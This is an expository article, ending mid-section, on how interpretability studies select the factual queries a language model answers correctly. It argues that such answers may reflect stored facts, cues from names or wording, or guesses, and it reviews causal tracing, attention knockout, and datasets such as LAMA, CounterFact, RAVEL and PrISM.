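# Test sets for interpreting factual recall in language models, and whether they show why an answer is correct

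## What a correct answer shows

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Models that have learned from enough text also reproduce facts this way. For example, a model may correctly continue "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". Interpretability researchers study what happens inside such models, and some use unfinished sentences like this one to find out where a model stores facts and how it retrieves them. They usually collect many such sentences, keep the ones the model completes correctly, and examine the model's internal computation only on those.

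Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the Lindgren example to argue that a model can produce a correct completion in different ways. The model may have stored the fact that Lindgren was born in Sweden. It may instead have stored nothing about her and respond to her name, because people with Swedish-sounding names are mostly born in Sweden. This is a shortcut, a regularity that yields an answer without the specific fact. Or the model may give "Sweden" only a slightly higher probability than many other places. The output is the same in all three cases, but it can differ on other inputs. A model that relies on the name would also place an invented person with a Swedish-sounding name in Sweden, and a model that guesses might switch to Denmark after a small change of wording.

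Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Astrid Lindgren, born in, Sweden). A query states the subject and relation and stops just before the object. In most studies, the answer counts as correct if the model's most probable continuation is the object or the beginning of it. If the object is Washington, for example, the model may produce only "Wash" in its first step.

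### Knowledge and lucky guesses

Work on language models has mostly treated a correct completion as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) traces this practice to a 2019 protocol, which counts a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". The paper compares this standard with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, several of which exclude lucky guesses on different grounds. Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as simply true belief, but he doesn't count a guess as a belief because a belief has to fit into a system of related beliefs. Robert Nozick, as Fierro and colleagues read him, requires justification, which a guess lacks. Linda Zagzebski requires that a person reach the truth because of the way they sought it. In her example, a careful judge convicts a man on fabricated evidence, and somebody then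 secretly swaps him for the real killer, so the judge deserves no credit for the right man going to prison.

It is harder to decide whether a shortcut counts as knowledge than whether a guess does. Fierro and colleagues retell a case in the tradition of Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 attacked the idea that justified true belief is enough for knowledge. A man sees a dog in a field and mistakes it for a sheep, while a real sheep stands out of sight behind it. His belief that there is a sheep in the field is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. A model that answers "Sweden" from the sound of Lindgren's name is in a somewhat similar position, because the name is decent evidence but the answer has no connection with Lindgren herself. Interpretability researchers can leave open whether this is knowledge, because a model that relies on the name does not retrieve the fact about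 Lindgren, so its computation cannot show how such retrieval works.

Even a confident correct answer may not settle whether a model knows a fact. Fierro and colleagues asked Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. These answers are inconsistent, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals under the definition that requires coherent beliefs, but it does under the definition that requires a justification, because it could explain the classification step by step.

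Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and found that Zagzebski's kind of definition was the most popular, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing with it. They suggest that interpretability could help to apply the definition by telling the mechanism of recall apart from that of guessing. There is a circularity in this, because to learn what recall looks like inside a model, researchers first need queries on which they have other grounds to think that the model recalls.

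### The parts of a transformer

The models in this research are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Much of this research uses GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

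Each layer has two parts. Attention lets one position read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there, so that the state $h$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer.

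The two most important positions in a query like the one about Lindgren are the last token of the name and the final word, "in". Information moves only forward through the sentence, so the state at "Astrid" cannot contain anything about "Lindgren", and the model first has the whole name available at its last token. The model must produce the answer at "in", and anything about Lindgren can reach that position only through attention.

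*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised account of recall for the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head, one of several units in a layer that read from other positions, copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers there combine the two names into a representation of one person. That representation triggers associations in the weights, such as playing basketball, and the MLP adds them to the state. Another attention head carries the result to the last position. The recalled content comes from the weights, and the input only triggers its retrieval. Beckmann adds that attention heads can also hold facts in their own weights, which the experiments support.

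### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which internal states matter for a factual answer. The method runs the model on one query under three conditions.

1. In the clean run the model processes the query normally. The researchers save every internal state and note the probability of the object $o$, written $P_{\text{clean}}(o)$.
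2. In the noised run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model now has little idea who the query is about, and the probability usually drops to a lower value, $P_{\text{noised}}(o)$.
3. In the patched run they add the same noise, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the damaged state with the saved clean one. All later computation continues from there and gives $P_{\text{patched}}(o)$.

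The total effect measures how much the answer depends on the subject, and the indirect effect measures how much of the answer a single restored state brings back:

$$\text{TE}(o) = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

$$\text{IE}(o) = P_{\text{patched}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)$$

In an invented example, "Sweden" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the noised run, so the total effect is 0.50. Restoring the state at the last token of "Lindgren" in layer 15 raises the probability to 0.40, so that state has an indirect effect of 0.30, three fifths of the total effect. Restoring the state at "born" in the same layer raises the probability only to 0.11, an indirect effect of 0.01. Repeating the patch for every position and layer shows which states have large indirect effects. In a real case from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adding noise to the subject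 of a query about the Space Needle's city reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 queries that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the noised ones. Restoring a state raised this probability most in two places. One was the final position in the last layers, as expected, because the output is computed from that position. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single state raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average.

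To separate the effects of MLP and attention, the researchers restored the outputs of only one or the other. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, and the result can therefore identify a region but not a single layer. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. The researchers then froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noised state. Restoring clean states in the lowest layers no longer recovered the answer, while restoring them in higher layers mostly still did. The MLP computation between these layers therefore seemed necessary to restore the answer.

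From this evidence, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject at its last token and output memorised properties of that subject, which attention in the higher layers then copies to the end of the query. They tested the idea by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would, for instance, associate the Space Needle with Paris. Such edits carried over to new wordings best when they targeted the last subject token in the middle layers. This result supports the proposal less than it seems to, because later work changed facts by editing layers that tracing does not pick out.

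### Attention knockout and the logit lens

Causal tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore an answer. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduces attention knockout to study how information travels to the answer. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the corresponding weight zero, so one position can no longer read from the other in that layer. The researchers then measure how far the probability of the answer falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of "Sweden" drops from 0.50 to 0.20 when the final position cannot read the name. This is a relative drop of 60%, so the answer depended heavily on that connection.

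Information blocked at one layer may already have crossed at an earlier one, so Geva and colleagues blocked nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. This reduces the leakage but does not rule it out. Cutting the final position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off in earlier layers from the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The final position therefore appears to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

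Knockout shows that something important moves between two positions, but not what it is. For the content Geva and colleagues relied on the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}(h)\, W_U$$

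where LayerNorm rescales the state and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the last state into scores for the vocabulary. The result is the prediction that the model would make if all remaining layers added nothing. In an invented case, "Sweden" might stand in 400th place after layer 10 and in first place after layer 35, which would suggest that the answer emerged somewhere between the two.

Through this lens, GPT-2's state at the last token of "Iron Man" in a late layer yields words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues took the 50 top-scoring tokens at the last subject position and measured what share also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive MLP layers early in the network reduced it by about 88% on average, while switching off attention reduced it by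 less than 30%.

They also applied the lens to attention outputs at the final position. In 68.2% of the queries for GPT-2, the model's eventual answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs at the same position. They therefore describe recall in three steps. Early MLP layers add many of the subject's properties at its last position, the relation reaches the final position, and attention then extracts the one property that matches the relation.

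Geva and colleagues broadly agree with Meng and colleagues on the route from the subject to the end of the query, but differ on what each component does along it. They credit earlier MLP layers, and in their account attention does more than carry a finished answer. Among cases where attention extracted the answer, at least one attention head stored the link between subject and answer in its own weights in 30.2% for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J.

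Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails to give plausible predictions for several other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top word in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. To address this, they developed the tuned lens, which first passes each state through a small learned transformation specific to its layer. The attention knockout results do not depend on the lens, so the order in which relation and subject arrive is better supported than the description of what the states contain.

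The relative contributions of attention and MLP layers also vary between models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a causal pattern in GPT-J much like the one in GPT-2 XL, except that the very first attention layers have a strong effect at the last subject token. It explains that attention there assembles the tokens of the name and does not recall the fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disputes the method behind such explanations, arguing that freezing a component in its noised condition does not suppress attention enough. By knocking out whole components, it finds that early attention contributes more than the MLP layers at the last subject token in models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

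### An average over different kinds of answer

All of these numbers for GPT-2 and GPT-J come from correctly answered queries. Geva and colleagues used 1,209 such queries for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J, drawn from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits. This selection excludes wrong answers, which can hardly show how a model retrieves the right one, but it keeps name-based answers and lucky guesses along with recalled facts. In the sample of Meng and colleagues, the correct answers had an average probability of 27.0%, which indicates that the model was far from certain on many of the queries it got right.

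The appendix to Meng and colleagues' paper includes examples in which the last token of the subject's name was not decisive. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly the title "Madame", which points to France without identifying anybody. In another query, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and GPT-2 XL seemed to rely on the word "performing" to predict that the person played the piano. Meng and colleagues describe this as a guess.

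An average cannot reveal how common such cases are. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 queries involve real recall and have an indirect effect of 0.20 at the last subject token, while the other 600 have an effect of 0.01. The average is

$$0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.086$$

These figures are invented, but the result is almost exactly the 8.7 points that Meng and colleagues measured for their strongest state. A thousand queries with an effect of 0.086 each would give the same average. A narrow confidence interval means that the mean is known precisely, not that any single query resembles it. The effects are also differences in absolute probability, so queries with a very probable answer can shift the average more than queries with a less probable one.

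In the invented case, the peak at the last subject token correctly describes the 400 recalled facts, though it is too faint, so a mixture of this kind would not refute the hypothesis about MLP layers. The error would be in assuming that the peak also describes the other 600. The size of that error in practice depends on the mix of queries in the set. Of the 1,209 CounterFact queries that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as possibly relying on a shortcut. A flag means that a cue was present and could have produced the answer, not that the model used it. The researchers could not count guesses, because their test for a guess requires several wordings of each fact and CounterFact supplies only one for this purpose.

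## Choosing facts and wording queries

Many of the facts in this research come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples and gives each relation an identifier, such as P19 for place of birth and P27 for country of citizenship. To turn these triples into a test set, researchers choose some relations, word them as queries and keep the queries that a model answers correctly. Each of these choices affects what a correct answer can show.

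### From a triple to a query

LAMA, a dataset that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, contains the triple (Thomas Ong, country of citizenship, Singapore). To test a model on this fact, a researcher needs a template, a reusable wording of the relation with a gap for the subject. One template for citizenship is "[X] is a citizen of", which becomes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of". If the model's most probable continuation is "Singapore", the query joins the known subset, the part of the dataset that the model answers correctly. Otherwise, the researcher drops the query. The known subset usually differs from model to model.

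It can be hard to decide whether an answer is correct. For the prompt "Haydn Bendall is originally from", GPT-2 XL's second choice was "England", while the object in LAMA is Essex. Essex is in England, but a comparison with the recorded object counts the answer as wrong. Citizenship avoids this problem because its objects are all countries, whereas a place of birth can be a town, a county or a country.

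A further difficulty is that the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, may split a long name into several, and researchers usually look only at the next token. For Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose tokenizer often splits names, Saynova and colleagues accept an answer if it has more than three characters and matches the start of the recorded object. "Constantin" therefore counts as Constantinople. Their examples also include the three-letter "Bed" for Bedford, so they may have counted the space before it. A first token can also fit more than one answer. Llama 2 7B continued a query about the citizenship of Ha Songmin, an invented person, with "South". Saynova and colleagues read this as South Korea, but it could also be the start of South Africa.

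Some researchers avoid the ambiguity by using only objects that are a single token. Single tokens mostly represent frequent strings, so this restriction tends to remove obscure places and long names. It also means that two models with different tokenizers are tested on different sets of facts.

### Rules for relations and templates

Saynova and colleagues built a dataset called PrISM, which sorts a model's answers by how the model probably reached them. They applied rules to triples from LAMA and templates from ParaRel, a 2021 collection by Elazar and colleagues that offers several wordings of each relation.

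The object has to come last, because the models under study only predict what follows. This excludes wordings such as "Singapore is the country of which Thomas Ong is a citizen".

The subject has to come first in the query so that researchers can damage or restore the states at its position and attribute the effect to the name. Information only moves forward through the text, so the state at "Ong" in "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" reflects only the name, whereas in "The country of citizenship of Thomas Ong is" it would reflect the relation too. This rule also excludes ordinary questions such as "Where was Thomas Ong born?".

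Saynova and colleagues left out relations whose subjects and objects overlap a lot, since a model could answer by copying from the subject, for example by naming Nokia as the maker of a Nokia phone. They also left out relations where most subjects share one of a few answers, which left seven relations. If nine in ten subjects had the answer "English", a model that always produced "English" would be right on 90% of the queries, and its known subset would contain no other answer.

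| Relation | Wikidata number | One of its templates | Number of templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | P19 | [X] was born in | 5 |
| Place of death | P20 | [X] passed away in | 8 |
| Country of citizenship | P27 | [X] is a citizen of | 7 |
| Field of work | P101 | [X] specializes in | 10 |
| Country of origin | P495 | [X] was developed in | 16 |
| Location of formation | P740 | [X] was founded in | 14 |
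| Capital of | P1376 | [X] is the capital of | 6 |

Not all the templates follow the rules. Three of those for field of work begin with words other than the subject, as in "The expertise of [X] is". Eight of the 14 templates for location of formation are also used for country of origin, so it is unclear whether "[X] was created in" should be completed with a city or a country. A year would also fit. When Saynova and colleagues replaced the subject in queries about location of formation with a generic one such as "It", GPT-2 XL mostly continued with years. A model could therefore have stored where a band formed and still give an answer that counts as wrong.

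The rules also allow queries about a person's place of birth, place of death or citizenship, even though the person's name is often a good clue to the answer. Saynova and colleagues wanted examples of answers based on such clues as a separate category, but a researcher who wants only stored facts has to remove them by other means.

### What LAMA, ParaRel and CounterFact contain

A relation's name gives little information about its subjects. Of the 936 subjects that LAMA lists for location of formation, 505 are musical groups and 105 are businesses, so an average over this relation mostly reflects musical groups. Country of origin covers films, television programmes, music, magazines and comics. If a model was trained on more text about films than about magazines, the average will also hide that difference.

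LAMA supplies the triples, and ParaRel provides several ways to query the same triple. Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records contains a subject, a template for the relation, the true object and a false one. In one record, the query is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true object is Virginia and the false one is Milan. In editing, researchers try to make the model produce the false object, while in studies of recall they use it as a fixed alternative to compare with the true answer.

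CounterFact offers only one wording per fact, and some of its queries are odd because Meng and colleagues let a language model continue the text before it had to predict the object. This usually made the query more fluent but sometimes changed its meaning. Among the 1,209 queries that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, Saynova and colleagues found eight that contain the word "not". One is "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", where "French" counts as correct although the completed sentence contradicts the fact.

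Researchers who use these 1,209 queries can easily compare their results with earlier work on the same facts. But the queries were chosen because GPT-2 XL answers them correctly, and another model may get some of them wrong or get them right for a different reason.

### RAVEL and its assumed causal model

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset for testing whether a model represents different properties of one subject separately, such as the continent Paris is in and the language people speak there. Unlike in LAMA, every subject of a given type has a value for every attribute of that type.

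| Type of subject | Attributes | Subjects | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

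Huang and colleagues use more varied prompts than ParaRel does. Some are unfinished sentences and others are fragments of structured data, with or without worked examples before them. Huang and colleagues also took sentences from Wikipedia that mention a subject without prompting for any of its attributes.

Their main experiment swaps part of a model's internal state between two prompts. The model processes "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers replace one feature of its state with the value the feature has when the model reads "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature seems to carry the continent. They then make the same swap for "People in Paris speak", where the answer should stay "French". The score for an attribute is

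$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

where Cause is the share of swaps that change the attribute as intended and Iso is the share that leave the other attributes alone.

Huang and colleagues generally evaluate only on instances where the model predicts the attribute correctly, because they want to explain why models succeed and to avoid any biases that different methods might have on wrong answers. These are good reasons to drop wrong answers, but the remaining correct answers may still come from different sources. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes draw on factual, linguistic or commonsense knowledge. For example, a model can form the past tense of most English verbs by rule, and it can often infer a laureate's gender from a first name.

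Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They use only cities and three attributes (country, continent and language), and they drop every example where the language model gets the original prompt or any of the prompts used for swaps wrong. They also state the causal model that they expect a method to find. It has an input text, a variable for each of the city's three attributes, a query variable for the attribute that the prompt asks about, and an output, which is the value of that attribute. For "Paris is on the continent of", the three attribute variables are France, Europe and French, the query variable is continent, and the output is Europe.

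This causal model leaves out how the attribute variables get their values. A language model could get France from a stored fact about Paris, but infer the country of a less familiar city from the spelling of its name. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave confident answers about the countries of invented towns, and they suspect it learned a link between the form of town names and countries. If a model infers the country from the name and then represents it as a feature, swapping that feature changes the answer just as it would if the model had recalled the country. A high score on the benchmark therefore shows that a method has found where the model represents the country, but not that the model recalled it.

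The causal model also treats country, continent and language as separate variables, although the country determines the continent and usually suggests the language. If a language model infers the language from the country, changing the country will change the language too, and the method loses points for a connection that exists in the model. This may be one reason for the modest results. The best method that Mueller and colleagues tested, distributed alignment search, learns directions in the model's state that behave like a given variable. For Google's Gemma-2 2B, it produced the expected output in 75% of the swaps for continent, 57% for country and 62% for language, averaged over layers. In the best layers, the figures were 85%, 67% and 70%. Half of the prompts ask for an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so a swap with no effect would score about 50%.

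### A relation that names barely predict

A researcher can choose a relation where shortcuts are of little use instead of filtering them out. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Fact Finding* (2023), which studies how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The 1,500 athletes play baseball, basketball or American football, and a typical query is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

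The Google DeepMind team bases its choice of facts on a distinction between memorising and generalising. In a pure memorisation task, earlier examples do not help a model with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers helps little in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. In a generalisation task, earlier examples reveal a rule that works on new ones.

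Many factual tasks fall between these extremes, and the team calls them memorisation with rules of thumb. Adding an "s" gives the right plural for most English nouns, but a speaker has to memorise "children". Similarly, a model might get most citizenships right from the sound of the name and need stored facts only for the exceptions. A known subset would then include both answers inferred from the name and answers recalled from stored facts.

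Recalling an athlete's sport is close to pure memorisation, but names give some clues. The team found that the last token of an athlete's name predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and that the name's cultural origin may help too. They judged that Pythia did much better than such clues would allow. This is better evidence of stored facts than a correct answer alone, because it compares the model's accuracy with what guessing from names could achieve. However, the comparison applies only to the set as a whole, so Pythia could still have used the surname for some athletes.

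Choosing this relation also makes guessing easier. With only three possible answers, a model that has stored none of the facts will be right about a third of the time if the sports are equally common, or for about 500 of 1,500 athletes. Lucky guesses are much rarer for a relation with hundreds of possible cities, but the names of people and towns contain more clues to the answer. Saynova and colleagues avoided relations with a few dominant answers, while the Google DeepMind team accepted a short list of answers to remove most of the clues in names.

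The cleanest examples of recall may also be among the hardest to explain in detail, even when researchers can find where in the model they happen. The team narrowed the recall of athletes' sports down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons but could not explain how these layers do it. They argue that this is unsurprising. When a task has a general rule, a researcher can look for the rule's intermediate steps inside the model. Pure memorisation has no such rule, so the full explanation may be no more than a list of athletes and sports.

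### Selecting queries in 2026

Researchers still select queries by whether the model favours the true answer, though the exact test varies. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) applies causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, and Mixtral 8x7B uses 2 of 8.

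Lu and colleagues shuffled the 21,919 CounterFact records and went through them until they had 256 usable queries for each model. A query had to pass three tests:

1. The true object and the false object are both single tokens.
2. The model scores the true object at least 1.0 higher than the false one.
3. Adding noise to the subject reduces this margin by at least 0.5.

Qwen3 needed 390 records to reach 256 queries, so about 66% passed. Mixtral needed 581, and about 44% passed.

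The scores here are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities, and a difference between two logits fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = e^{\,\ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{false})}$$

A margin of 1.0 means the true object is about 2.7 times as probable as the false one. The true object does not have to be the model's most probable answer, so in this respect the test is weaker than the usual requirement of a correct answer. For Virginia State Route 33, "Virginia" only has to score higher than "Milan", and a model could do that by recognising an American road or by copying the first word of the subject.

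The noise test improves on that requirement. If the wording alone suggests the answer, adding noise to the subject should make little difference, so the query will tend to fail the test. But noise also destroys the clues in a name, so a query that the model answers from the name can pass as easily as one it answers from a stored fact.

This matters for the study's main result. In Qwen3, restoring the output of all experts in layer 44 at the final position raised the margin by an average of 0.901 over 128 held-out validation queries. Restoring only expert 69 raised it by 0.463, while a patch taken from a different fact did not help. In Mixtral, no single expert stood out. The expert that Lu and colleagues had selected did worse than the other active one, and the effect seemed to depend on the pair.

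The contribution of Qwen3's expert varied widely between relations. On average, it raised the margin by 1.240 for the administrative location of a place and by 0.826 for citizenship, but by only 0.018 for genre and 0.042 for the position an athlete plays. These averages are rough because each comes from six to nine queries. The expert might help to retrieve stored facts about places, or it might pass on a country that the model has inferred from a name. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations because the selection allows queries that can be answered either way.

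### What a correct answer leaves open

PrISM includes queries about people who do not exist, which show how much a correctness test can miss. For the invented name Serok Nuvrome, GPT-2 XL ranked "Ukraine" among its three most probable continuations for six of the seven wordings of the citizenship query. Saynova and colleagues attribute this to the name. For Balo Windhair, also invented, the model ranked "Canada" among its top three for five wordings, which they attribute to the wording of the query.

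Neither answer can be correct, because neither is about a real person. But suppose a real Ukrainian were named Serok Nuvrome and appeared in Wikidata, but was so obscure that GPT-2 XL's training data never mentioned him. If "Ukraine" were the model's top prediction, the query about him would go into the known subset with the one about Thomas Ong. The researcher would have a matching object for both men but no record of whether the training data mentioned either of them.

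## Detecting answers given away by names or wording

A correct answer about a real person may come from the name or the wording. GPT-2 XL's answers about two invented people, Serok Nuvrome and Balo Windhair, seem to come from these cues. Finding such answers requires a test for each kind of cue. Such tests go back to two studies of BERT, a Google model from 2018. Unlike GPT-2, BERT fills in a blank anywhere in a sentence and reads the words on both sides of it.

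### Names that help too much

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) compares BERT to a person taking a quiz. The person seems to know that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, until they say that Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, is a native speaker of Italian. BERT gave both answers. It also chose Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

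A model can score well on LAMA by guessing from names because those guesses are usually correct. To find out how much BERT gained from this, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions with helpful names. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

The first filter deletes a triple if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of all triples and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter applies to people. It splits "Jean Marais" at the space and has BERT complete the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language:", then does the same with "Marais". If French is among the three most probable answers for either part, the filter deletes the triple. For other relations, "city" or "country" replaces "language". The second filter removed 58% of the triples about native language and 56% of those about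 nationality. It measures BERT's associations, which can differ from how common a name really is. For example, BERT did not rank Japan in the top three for "Inoue", although it is a common Japanese surname. The filter deleted Harumi Inoue because BERT connected "Harumi" with Japan.

On the full LAMA data, the smaller of two BERT models ranked the correct answer first for 29.2% of the questions. Its score fell to 22.3% after the first filter and to 20.2% after both, so most of the loss came from answers that were part of the subject's name. But the second filter covered only seven relations, and the score is an average over all relations, so the filter's effect on questions about people was larger than the 2-point drop suggests.

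BERT's lower score on LAMA-UHN could mean that it used the names, but the deleted questions could also have been easier for some other reason. One version of Poerner and colleagues' own model provides a useful comparison because it replaces the name with a vector learned from Wikipedia, which identifies the person or thing without revealing the spelling. That version scored 29.1% on the full data and 28.2% on LAMA-UHN. If the deleted questions had been easier in general, its score should have fallen much further. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors also add knowledge that BERT may lack.

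### Wording that suggests the answer

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, studied the other part of the query. In LAMA, a few answers account for many of the facts about each relation. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but in which each relation's answers appear equally often, and ran the larger BERT model on both datasets.

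| Average over relations | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Queries covered by BERT's five most common predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Correct predictions | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The correct answers in WIKI-UNI are far more varied, but BERT's predictions hardly changed. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between its predictions on the two datasets was above 0.8. The wording need not explain the whole fall in accuracy, because a uniform set contains more rare objects and BERT may have stored fewer facts about them.

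Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, leaving BERT only "was born in" between two blanks. In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions without a subject had a correlation above 0.6 with its predictions for the full WIKI-UNI queries. The researchers call this guided guessing, in which the template suggests a range of answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

This also casts doubt on the search for better templates. For the place where a person worked, the template "[X] used to work in" gave 11.01% correct answers on LAMA, while "[X] was born in" gave 40.25%. The second template is about a different fact, but without a subject it produces answers much closer to those LAMA happens to contain. For citizenship, "[X] returned to" reached 43.58% and "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored zero. Grammar probably contributed to the zero, because the gap needs an adjective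 such as "French" and LAMA records "France".

These correlations compare how often each answer occurs across a whole relation, so they cannot identify which individual answers came from the wording. The same is true of the measure in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which replaces the subject with meaningless tokens and computes

$$\text{bias level} = 1 - \frac{H}{H_{\max}}$$

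where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities of the candidate answers, a measure of how evenly they spread, and $H_{\max}$ is its value when all candidates are equally probable. With four equally probable candidates the bias level is 0. If one candidate has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, it is about 0.58. Two templates for the same relation can differ a lot. For the relation "instance of", the word "science" had an average probability of 8.30% over all templates but 52.79% with "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

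### Three filters for a single answer

Saynova and colleagues turned these ideas into three filters, each of which checks one query paired with one answer. They run the filters on the model under study, because BERT may associate a name with a country when GPT-2 XL does not.

1. The string filter flags an answer that matches part of the subject. GPT-2 XL continued "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".
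2. The name filter puts the subject into the sentence "[X] is a common name in the following country:" and into a matching one that asks for a city. It flags the answer if it is among the model's ten most probable next tokens for either sentence.
3. The prompt filter puts a generic subject into the original template, such as "He" or "She" for a person, "It" for a film or "The city" for a capital. It flags the answer if it is among the ten most probable next tokens.

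GPT-2 XL correctly completes the query "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore". The string filter finds no match between "Singapore" and "Thomas Ong". For the name filter, the model continues "Thomas Ong is a common name in the following country:" and the same sentence with "city" in place of "country". Singapore is both a country and a city, but it is not among the top ten continuations of either sentence. For the prompt filter, the model continues "He is a citizen of" and "She is a citizen of", and Singapore is again not in the top ten. PrISM therefore records no cue for this answer and can treat it as a possible case of exact fact recall.

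Saynova and colleagues' name filter tests the whole name and looks at ten answers, whereas Poerner and colleagues' earlier filter tested each part of the name separately and looked at three. Looking at more answers produces more flags, but testing only the whole name may miss an association that the surname alone would reveal.

The string filter can also miss answers that resemble the subject. A model could correctly answer that Niger borders Nigeria by producing a similar word, but the filter misses this pair because "Niger" does not contain "Nigeria". *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) removes pairs with a Jaro-Winkler score above 0.8. This score runs from 0 to 1 and counts matching letters in similar positions, with a bonus for a shared beginning. Niger and Nigeria score about 0.94, but "Bank of Canada" and "Canada" score only about 0.65 because the match comes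 at the end, so a careful researcher would use both the string filter and the Jaro-Winkler score.

### The 1,209 known CounterFact queries

GPT-2 XL answers 1,209 CounterFact queries correctly. Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 of them: 335 for the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both. The string filter flagged none.

They also looked up how often people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page in 2019, as a rough measure of how often the subject appeared in the model's training data. They consider GPT-2 XL unlikely to have memorised a fact if its subject scores below 1,000. 365 queries scored below this threshold and 816 scored above it, for a total of 1,181, so 28 queries are missing from the count. The flags and page views combine as follows; the paper gives most of these numbers, and the rest follow by subtraction.

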